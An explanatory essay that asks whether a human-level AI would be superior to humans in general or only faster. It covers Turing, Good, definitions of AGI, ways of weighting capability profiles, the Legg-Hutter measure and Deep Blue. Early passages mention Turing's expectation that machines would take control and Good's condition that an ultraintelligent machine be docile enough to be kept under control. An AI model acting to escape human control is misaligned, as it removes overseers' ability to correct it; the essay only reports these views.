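# Would a computer with human-level intelligence be superior to humans in general, or only faster at some tasks?

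## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that matches a person's intellectual abilities. Researchers define the match in several ways, commonly as at least median human performance on most cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Some people expect such a machine to be superior to humans in general from the day it exists, because it would add a computer's strengths to a human range of abilities. Others think that a computer's only real strength is speed, that intelligence brings human failings with it, or that a person with a good computer can keep up with any computer working alone.

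### Three questions in one

People who disagree about this are often answering different questions: whether the machine is only faster than people, whether it is better than people at most intellectual tasks, or whether it is better than a person working with a machine.

Suppose a translator needs a week to translate a long contract and a program needs a minute. If the two translations are equally good, the program has only a speed advantage. If the program's translation is better than any the translator could produce even in a year, the program has a quality advantage. In practice the difference can be hard to see, because few translators ever get a year to work on one contract.

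A claim that a machine is superior to people in general has to cover many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and account for any tasks the machine does worse. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but nobody concludes that it is superior to people in general. Judging general superiority requires weighing some tasks against others unless the machine has dominance, which means it is at least as good as people on every task and better on some.

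The result of comparing a machine with a person can change if the person is allowed to use the machine. A program might outperform every lawyer who works unaided and still do worse than a lawyer who uses it, so general superiority would not prove that people have nothing to add. Conversely, a machine that is useless at most tasks may be so good at one that a human partner only makes its results worse.

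### From fast calculators to ultraintelligent machines

Scientists who knew the first digital computers usually thought the machines could only calculate quickly. The British mathematician Alan Turing described this view and then disputed it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing said that most scientists probably thought the phrase "mechanical brains" was a newspaper stunt. They could cite a good authority, Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that this fairly described how people used computers in 1951. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen.

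Turing objected that Lovelace's remark described how people used computers but left open how they could use them. He argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. Turing noted that the argument assumes the computer has enough storage and speed, and that calculation could in principle predict a brain's behaviour, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. Existing computers had too little storage. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of the day, but he thought that existing machines "may well have the speed". Nobody knew how to write the program. If Turing was right, a thinking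 machine would need much more than speed, which computers may already have had in 1951.

In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's reasons were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, neither of which has much to do with fast calculation. Turing also expected the machines to overtake people despite making mistakes at times, as mathematicians do. Intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines' standard, and Turing expected the machines to take control at some stage. Turing only sketched the reasons for this forecast and did not estimate how long the overtaking would take.

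The best-known version of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

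Good's definition covers only machines far above the human level, not those that merely match people. Good connected the two in a reply to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. If that is right, engineers who could build a human-level machine could go far past that level by spending as much again. Good's reply depends on this factor of two, but Good gave no calculation for it.

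Good also did not expect speed alone to be enough. He supposed that computers would reach perhaps a million times the brain's pulse rate, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to carry out a vast number of operations in parallel, as the brain does. Until such a machine existed, he thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. But he added that a large part of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, because ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. If the same holds elsewhere, the human share of the partnership will shrink as programmers learn more.

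Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to a quotation reprinted on the website organism.earth. Nobody had built one by then. That counts against his judgment of the engineering, but it doesn't affect his argument about what happens after machines reach human-level intelligence.

### Terms a newcomer needs

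Turing and Good wrote before most of today's vocabulary existed. The definitions below come from the glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones. A chess engine, for example, takes a chess position, examines sequences of possible moves and outputs the move with the best score. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do little besides play chess. General-purpose AI can perform a variety of tasks, such as summarising a text, writing a program and drawing a picture.

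Many general-purpose systems have a large language model at their core, which developers train on large amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. A language model by itself produces text, but it can work as an agent when connected to tools and to software that lets it plan and keep notes.

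A model is first trained and then run. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its outputs. The main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model runs each time somebody asks it a question, a process engineers call inference. "Fast" can therefore describe how quickly a machine learns or how quickly it answers, and a machine may be fast at only one of these.

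Speed is also hard to separate from quality, because a faster machine can use the time it saves to produce a better answer. Since about 2024, developers have trained "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Using more computing power on each question lets these systems solve harder problems, above all in mathematics, coding and science.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to measure and compare systems. Benchmarks supply much of the evidence about what AI can do, but they have known weaknesses. A model's training data may include the test questions, which inflates its score. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. They call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel at a difficult test and fail at a basic task. A capability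 profile, which lists how well a person or machine does on each kind of task, shows this unevenness, which a single score would hide.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though writers set different thresholds for it. Superintelligence is general ability far above the human level, so a program that beats everyone at only one game does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

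### Why the answer matters for forecasting

Forecasters often ask when AI will reach human level, and treat that date as the one to prepare for. This makes sense if a human-level machine would be like a capable new colleague, perhaps a quick one, but not if it would already be superior to humans in general when it arrives.

The first computer with human-level intelligence will probably be superior to humans at some tasks, because machine abilities develop unevenly. A machine reaches the human median on most tasks only when enough of its weaker abilities have caught up, and by then its stronger ones may be far beyond any person's. Genewein and colleagues argue that today's models already outdo people at many things and mainly lack breadth, so the first system to count as AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". Much of the effect on the world could then come before any system counts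 as AGI. But being superhuman on many tasks falls short of being superior in general, and the argument allows for a first AGI that does worse than most people at a fair number of things.

A second argument is that machines would not stay at the human level for long. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls that level "a minor pit stop" and gives biological reasons why nothing special should happen there. The human brain was limited by slow neurons and the width of the birth canal, among other things, and machines face neither limit. The essay quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 2008 suggested an answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, "Yes, but only briefly." The biological limits are a good reason to doubt that progress would stop exactly at the human level, but Vinge's claim about how quickly machines would move past it needs a different kind of evidence.

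Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together, these give roughly a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the amount of useful computation available to AI. Even with no further growth in spending, they expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years, so a machine that matched one expert at enormous expense would soon be much cheaper to run.

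How much extra ability comes from extra computation is much less certain. If each equal step in ability needs several times as much computation as the step before, progress could be slow even while computation grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues accept this and say it is hard to predict where progress will level off. They still think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count many AI systems working together. They also suggest that society may face a series of large changes rather than the single step people now picture.

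For anyone interested in employment, the threshold that matters may instead be the point at which a person can no longer improve on the machine's results. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence this way, as a system that does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They decide against it, partly because this bar could be much higher than their own. They also worry that readers would think people had become obsolete, when people would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

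### The positions, and what evidence could bear on them

On the speed-only view, a human-level machine would reach the same answers as people, only sooner. This view gains support if experts with no time limit, or large groups of them, get the same results as the machine. It loses support if a machine solves problems that able people had worked on for decades without success, though a defender can always reply that a few more decades would have been enough.

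Another view is that any machine with real intelligence may have to rely on heuristics, as people do, and so would share human fallibility. Heuristics are methods that usually give a good answer quickly but are sometimes wrong. Evidence that machines become less inventive as they become more accurate would support this view. A machine that was both more inventive and more accurate than people at the same work would be strong evidence against it.

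People who think that a human-level machine would be broadly superior need evidence that it would do well across many kinds of task. A record score on one benchmark is weak evidence of this. They need to show few serious weaknesses across real work and unfamiliar problems as well as standard tests. Persistent failures at things most people find easy would count against their view, especially if they continued over several generations of models.

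The team view holds that a human-AI team, a person and an AI system that produce one result together, can match or beat the AI alone. A fair test measures the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same tasks. If the team beats the person alone, that shows augmentation, which is useful to an employer but doesn't show whether the person improved on the AI's work. Synergy is the stronger result, in which the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Synergy may not last, since a person who improves on one year's system may have nothing to add to its successor.

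## What "human-level" and "superior in general" mean

Whether a human-level machine would be superior to people depends partly on what "human-level" means. Writers on AI use the phrase in at least four senses. In the strictest sense, a human-level machine is superior to people almost by definition, but the looser senses leave the question open. "Superior in general" is no clearer, and some writers doubt that one mind can be superior to another in general.

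### Four readings of "human-level"

On the every-skill reading, a machine is human-level once it is at least as good as a person at every mental skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test along these lines. It defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each area is worth at most 10 points out of 100, so exceptional mathematical ability can't make up for weakness elsewhere, and a machine can score 100 only by reaching the standard in every area. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten areas, and that a college degree is not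 enough.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. It got only 3 points for speed, one of the ten areas, because it was slow at tasks that involve images or sound. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a system with gaps like these fails a test that requires parity in every area.

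On the average reading, a machine is human-level when its strengths offset its weaknesses enough to make it roughly equal to a person. People who call a machine "about as smart as a human overall" usually mean something like this. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, considers a similar idea, a machine that is "competitive with a human" because it has some superhuman talents, even though it lacks some human skills. AI Impacts avoids this usage because the phrase is hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman.

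Under the median reading, a machine is human-level if it performs at least as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. This standard is lenient because the machine can fail at the remaining tasks, and because median performance is low in skills that take years of training. The median adult cannot interpret a chest X-ray or draft a contract in Portuguese, so a machine can beat the median at both and still be useless to a hospital or a law firm.

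On the cost reading, a machine is human-level when it can do a person's work for what a person costs. AI Impacts separates this from matching a person at any price. A machine that equalled a person but cost ten billion dollars a year to run would take nobody's job, but it would still matter to anyone worried about how people will react to such machines or what the machines might do. Two surveys of experts, in 2016 and 2022, combined the cost reading with the every-skill reading by defining "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

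If human-level is defined by cost, it is unclear how to classify machines whose work is cheaper but slightly worse. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser because they are so much cheaper, although their haircuts are a bit worse in some way. If such machines don't count as human-level, machines could replace everybody without ever reaching human level. If they do count, AI Impacts asks where the line is, since buyers already prefer many machine-made things to handmade ones and nobody concludes that the machines are human-level.

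All four readings also need a person to compare the machine with. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human" is not a fixed standard. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to set them or how much time and equipment to allow. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources. Genewein and colleagues add that the human standard changes, since people can do more with better technology and schooling. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. To keep the standard fixed, Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with today's median individual.

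### Grace's argument that "human-level" means far above human

Katja Grace argues in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that the term "human-level" is misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with humans on equal terms, while a machine that fit the description would be what we usually think of as extremely superhuman.

The argument starts from the every-skill reading, on which a machine is human-level only when it has all human skills. It adds that a machine's skills develop at different rates, so they reach the human level at different dates, and the machine becomes human-level only when the slowest skill does. Grace also assumes, without stating it, that skills that reach the human level early go on improving. By the time the last skill reaches that level, therefore, many of the others are already far beyond it. Grace's example is arithmetic, at which a human-level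 AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person.

A machine becomes human-level at time *T*, when the last of its skills reaches the human level. If skill *i* reached that level at time *t*ᵢ, it has had *T* − *t*ᵢ years to improve beyond it. Computers passed people at arithmetic around 1950, so if the last skill reaches the human level in 2040, arithmetic will have had about ninety years to improve.

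The premise about different rates is hard to dispute, since machines have already passed people at some things and not at others. The unstated premise is weaker. Some skills, such as spelling and noughts and crosses, have a ceiling because nobody can do better than make no mistakes. A machine that learns a skill by imitating people might also level off near their standard. And the last few skills could all depend on one missing ability, such as lasting memory. If so, they would arrive together once engineers supplied it, and the machine would be only just human-level at all of them. These exceptions weaken the conclusion from "far ahead at nearly everything" to "far ahead at some things and behind at none". That is still dominance, so if "human-level" means human-level at every skill, the machine would be superior to people in general, even if most of its skills were ordinary.

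This result comes largely from the definition. If a machine must match humans at every skill to count as human-level, it will have no weaknesses relative to them, but it will also take longer to qualify. AI Impacts, which uses this definition, warns that predictions about such a machine may come true before one technically exists. For example, a system that could do everything except learn a new colleague's habits might transform the economy for years without counting as human-level.

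The conclusion does not follow if "human-level" means that the machine's weighted average across skills equals a person's. Any lead on one skill must then be offset by deficits on others. A machine that developed unevenly would be far better than people at some things, correspondingly worse at others, and by definition no better overall.

On the median reading, the conclusion partly holds. By the time a machine has passed the median human in enough skills to qualify, it is likely to be well above the median in the skills where it did so earliest, but it may still be far below in others. Genewein and colleagues use this reading for AGI. They forecast that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because today's models mainly lack breadth. This forecast depends on a more general system keeping the strengths of its predecessors, which seems likely, although a developer could trade some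 of them away to save money.

Genewein and colleagues set a much stricter standard for superintelligence, which must outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts in virtually every domain of human activity. Those experts may come from the whole human population, and they may work through their most gifted member or through a team of the ideal size. A machine that performed at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. It would be better than almost any individual at almost everything, because no individual is an expert in more than a few fields, but it might discover nothing that a university could not. "Superior to humans" can therefore mean superior to each person or to people working together, and the first standard is much easier to meet.

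The cost reading gives Grace's argument the least support. A machine can qualify by doing a job slightly worse than a person but faster and at a lower price, so a speed advantage could be enough. If the reading covers only one occupation, a machine could also qualify regardless of its other skills. But Grace notes that the first machine to match people, whatever its price, could come years before one that matches them at a human price. If computing costs fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues expect, a machine that starts at a thousand times a person's wage would come down to that wage in about five years. Engineers would presumably keep improving their best systems in the meantime, so the first human-level machine that an ordinary employer could afford might be an old model, well behind the best ones.

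### Four skills and two machines

Every reading except the every-skill one requires someone to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. The table compares a person with two imaginary machines on four skills. The person scores 100 on each.

| | Calculation | Writing | Planning | Learning on the job | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
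| Person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uneven machine | 300 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 125 | 80 |
| Dominant machine | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 120 |

With equal weights, the uneven machine averages 125 and looks clearly superior to the person. If planning and learning count for 0.4 each and the other two skills for 0.1 each, the same machine gets 30 + 10 + 24 + 16 = 80 and looks clearly inferior. If planning and learning have the same weight, the machine is ahead when calculation counts for more than half as much as either of them, and behind when it counts for less. An accounting firm and a school might reasonably choose different weights.

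The dominant machine is what the uneven one would become if its two weak skills rose just to the human level, as in Grace's argument. If *w* is the weight on calculation, the machine averages 100 + 200*w*, compared with the person's 100. It is superior if calculation has any weight, and level with the person if calculation has none. But with a weight of only 0.001, it averages 100.2. A machine that matched an ordinary person in everything except arithmetic, where it was far better, would resemble a person with a very good calculator. Dominance shows that the machine is better, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters.

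Scoring each area also involves choices. If 300 means the machine does three times as many sums in an hour as a person, a real computer should score in the billions, and its average would be enormous even if it could do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by capping the score in each area. With a cap of 100, the uneven machine scores 100, 100, 60 and 40, for an average of 75, and the person's average is higher even with equal weights.

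The choice of average also matters. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another. An intelligent system needs its abilities to work together, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. Fourati therefore uses an average with an adjustable exponent *p*, which for *n* scores *s*ᵢ is (Σ *s*ᵢ^*p* / *n*)^(1/*p*). When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls below 1, low scores pull the result down more, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

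With equal weights and no cap, the uneven machine gets 125 on the ordinary average, about 92 when *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean), about 73 when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean), and 40 when only its lowest score counts. People who think weaknesses are crippling will disagree about this machine with people who think strengths make up for them, even if they all accept the same scores and weights. The dominant machine gets about 132, 120 and 100 on the three stricter measures, so it never falls behind the person.

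When Fourati applied these averages to GPT-5, its total fell from 58 on the ordinary average to 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean, because it had scored zero for long-term memory storage. The 16 depends on a tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for that zero, since a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. Fourati's preferred summary, which averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, gives GPT-5 a score of 24. There is a good case for penalising gaps, but choosing this range is another judgment about how much a gap should matter. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

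### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some critics think the trouble with the weights shows that the comparison itself is a mistake. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". People tend to picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, geniuses above them and future machines higher still. Kelly compares this to the old idea of evolution as a ladder leading up to humans, although every species alive today has been evolving for equally long.

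Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but its other abilities are weaker than ours. Similarly, a search engine stores billions of pages, yet we don't call it a superhuman intelligence, because we do many things better.

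In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give a more careful version of this view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree, but along a huge number of dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list or weigh those dimensions. One could always build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another formula, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer.

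They also object to "human-level" as a standard. The standard shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is vague, as the four-skill example shows. It is also arguably unprincipled, because it favours what humans happen to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, and nobody uses them as the standard. People can achieve their goals in only a narrow range of places, and would fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space.

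Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. Even within a single field, it may have a brilliant insight and then make an error that few people would make. In one of their examples, researchers alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, confidently mislabels it. Critics take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence.

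A strange failure at an easy task does not show that a machine lacks outstanding general intelligence. Nor does a high IQ score show that it has humanlike abilities elsewhere, because any link between test scores and other abilities has been studied only in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that AI will pass through a stage of being humanlike overall as it improves. They deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or a three-quarter mark that AI would have to pass, as a climber does on a mountain.

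### Superiority without a scale

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten argues that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions, and that Kelly conflates the two questions. He thinks intelligence may well have many dimensions, though he treats this as an open question for machines. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and therefore vastly better at the position, however the skills are weighted.

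This is a good answer to the claim that general superiority makes no sense, because "better in general" has a clear meaning in at least one kind of case, where one side dominates. Felten does not say that machines have reached that point. If machine intelligence stays multidimensional, Felten expects machines to pass us in one dimension after another, and people may live for a while with machines that are better at some things and worse at others. During that period, the critics are right that there may be no fact about which is smarter overall.

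A reader who commented on the post fairly objected that everyone more or less knows the component skills of a centre fielder, but it isn't clear that we understand those of intelligence as well. A claim of dominance needs an agreed list of skills, though it doesn't need weights for them. If the list leaves out something that people do well, the machine may appear to dominate only because nobody tested that skill.

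### Whether trade-offs rule out a mind best at everything

Kelly also argues that dominance is impossible in practice, even if it makes sense in theory, because "you cannot optimize every dimension", and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Different machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does, and Kelly expects the same of minds.

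Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give this idea a technical basis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. They also argue that a system that spends a fixed amount of energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over many, and that if the number of tasks is infinite, the share for each shrinks to nothing. They consider people specialists too. In their view, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can run a program that plays much better.

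Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the human brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

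On that point Goldfeder and colleagues seem right. But the argument from trade-offs applies to a generalist and a specialist with the same resources, and a machine that competes with people doesn't have to be limited to the resources we have. Suppose a data centre has enough computing power for a thousand specialist programs, each better than people at a different task, and a program that passes each task to the right one. A specialist with the whole data centre to itself would do its task at least as well as any part of this system, but the system could still beat a person at all thousand tasks. Kelly's physical machines are hard to combine because a crane and a sprinter's legs get in each other's way, whereas programs can share a computer fairly easily. Trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that one mind could be the best possible at everything, but being better than people at everything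 is a much lower standard, as Felten also points out.

Goldfeder and colleagues aim for something close to general superiority. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in their title "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do", and can also do useful tasks that people cannot. They want AI research to pursue it through specialisation, and they measure it by how quickly a system learns a new task. A system that met their definition would surpass people at every important task it had learned.

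### The Legg-Hutter measure

The objection that all weights are arbitrary would fail if somebody found weights that were not. The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, may be a person or a machine. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to give the probability of what the agent observes next, together with a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess one head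 every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V measures success on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means that we add V over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all count equally.

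Each environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The weight halves with each additional bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion. The weighted sum, Υ(π), is a single number called the agent's universal intelligence.

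Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An intelligent agent has to expect simple patterns before complicated ones, so success in simple environments counts most in the measure.

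The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many and the program fails at nearly all the others. Even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter give no score for people, but they suggest that a person's might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because the brain is specialised for information from human senses. No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The measure gives "superior in general" an exact meaning, but no one can yet use it to determine whether any actual machine is superior to a person.

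It also puts nearly all the weight on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Running a hospital or bringing up a child would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe. A machine could therefore outscore a person by solving tiny puzzles that no one cares about. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is the main justification for the weights.

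The choice of reference computer is a more damaging problem. A pattern that takes a long program on one computer may take a short one on another, so changing the computer changes the weights. Legg and Hutter admit that this can change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved how large the effect can be.

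Leike and Hutter's proof starts with the agent that has the highest possible score on one reference computer. They define an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as this agent's, and always gives full reward to an agent that starts with any other action. They then choose a new reference computer that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. The original agent now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, they show that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen reference computer. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody identifies a natural reference computer.

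Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their proofs are unnatural. One might exclude such computers, but researchers have not found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only computers that a short program can translate into some standard computer's language, but this doesn't settle which computer should be the standard. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say that they don't use the score literally, but to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence far apart on it. That idea requires much less than an exact ranking, but it does assume that reasonable choices of weights would produce the same ranking when differences are large.

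### How far dominance can reach

Dominance avoids the problem of weights, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other if every computable environment counts. For any agent, however foolish, one can describe an environment that favours it over a given rival. The first time the agent does something the rival would not do, the environment rewards that choice for ever and punishes every other. Similarly, if the correct answer to each question in a quiz is whatever your neighbour would say, your neighbour will do better than any genius. A claim that a machine dominates people therefore has to leave such tasks out, which means choosing a list of tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest tasks of "current and future human interest" as a natural limit for anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad.

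Even on that list, machines may never strictly dominate humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some strengths as long as machines have a different architecture from ours. A single minor human advantage would rule out strict dominance, yet a machine ahead of us at everything except recognising sarcasm would still seem superior in general.

A machine can fall slightly short of dominance and still score higher overall under almost any sensible weighting. If a machine scores 200 on 98 tasks and 50 on the other two, and a person scores 100 on all of them, the person has the higher weighted average only if those two tasks carry more than two thirds of the total weight. That weighting would be reasonable if everything else depended on the two tasks, as it might if one of them were lasting memory, but not if they had little bearing on the rest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel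 make a judgment of this kind when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If a chess program can be narrower than a person under nearly all plausible weightings, some machine could one day be superior to a person under nearly all of them too.

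## What greater speed can and cannot do

### The case that Deep Blue had only speed

People who think speed is all computers have often cite Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov. In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Piero Scaruffi (2018) cites IBM's figures that Deep Blue could examine 200 million chess positions a second and Kasparov about three. He asks whether the smarter player is the one who can become world champion by examining three positions a second or the one who needs 200 million. Deep Blue played chess better than its creators, just as a medieval clock kept time better than any human brain, but nobody thinks clocks are intelligent.

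The argument relies on a sensible view of intelligence as what a mind can achieve with limited means. If one student sees the trick in a puzzle and another tries all ten thousand combinations, most teachers would call the first one brighter, even if the second finishes sooner. Kasparov's earlier match against Deep Blue, in 1996, strengthens the argument. The machine lost even though it already had what *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* calls a "33 million to 1 advantage" in speed. Whatever Kasparov did with three positions a second more than made up for that difference.

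### Whether a win by calculation shows a lack of intelligence

Extra speed explains only a small part of why Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 but beat him in 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account by three of its builders, reports that the 1996 machine searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million in its longer searches and got close to 200 million only in quiet positions, so it was at most about two and a half times as fast. The team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, covering things like king safety and trapped pieces. Some of the new features addressed problems they had seen in the games against Kasparov.

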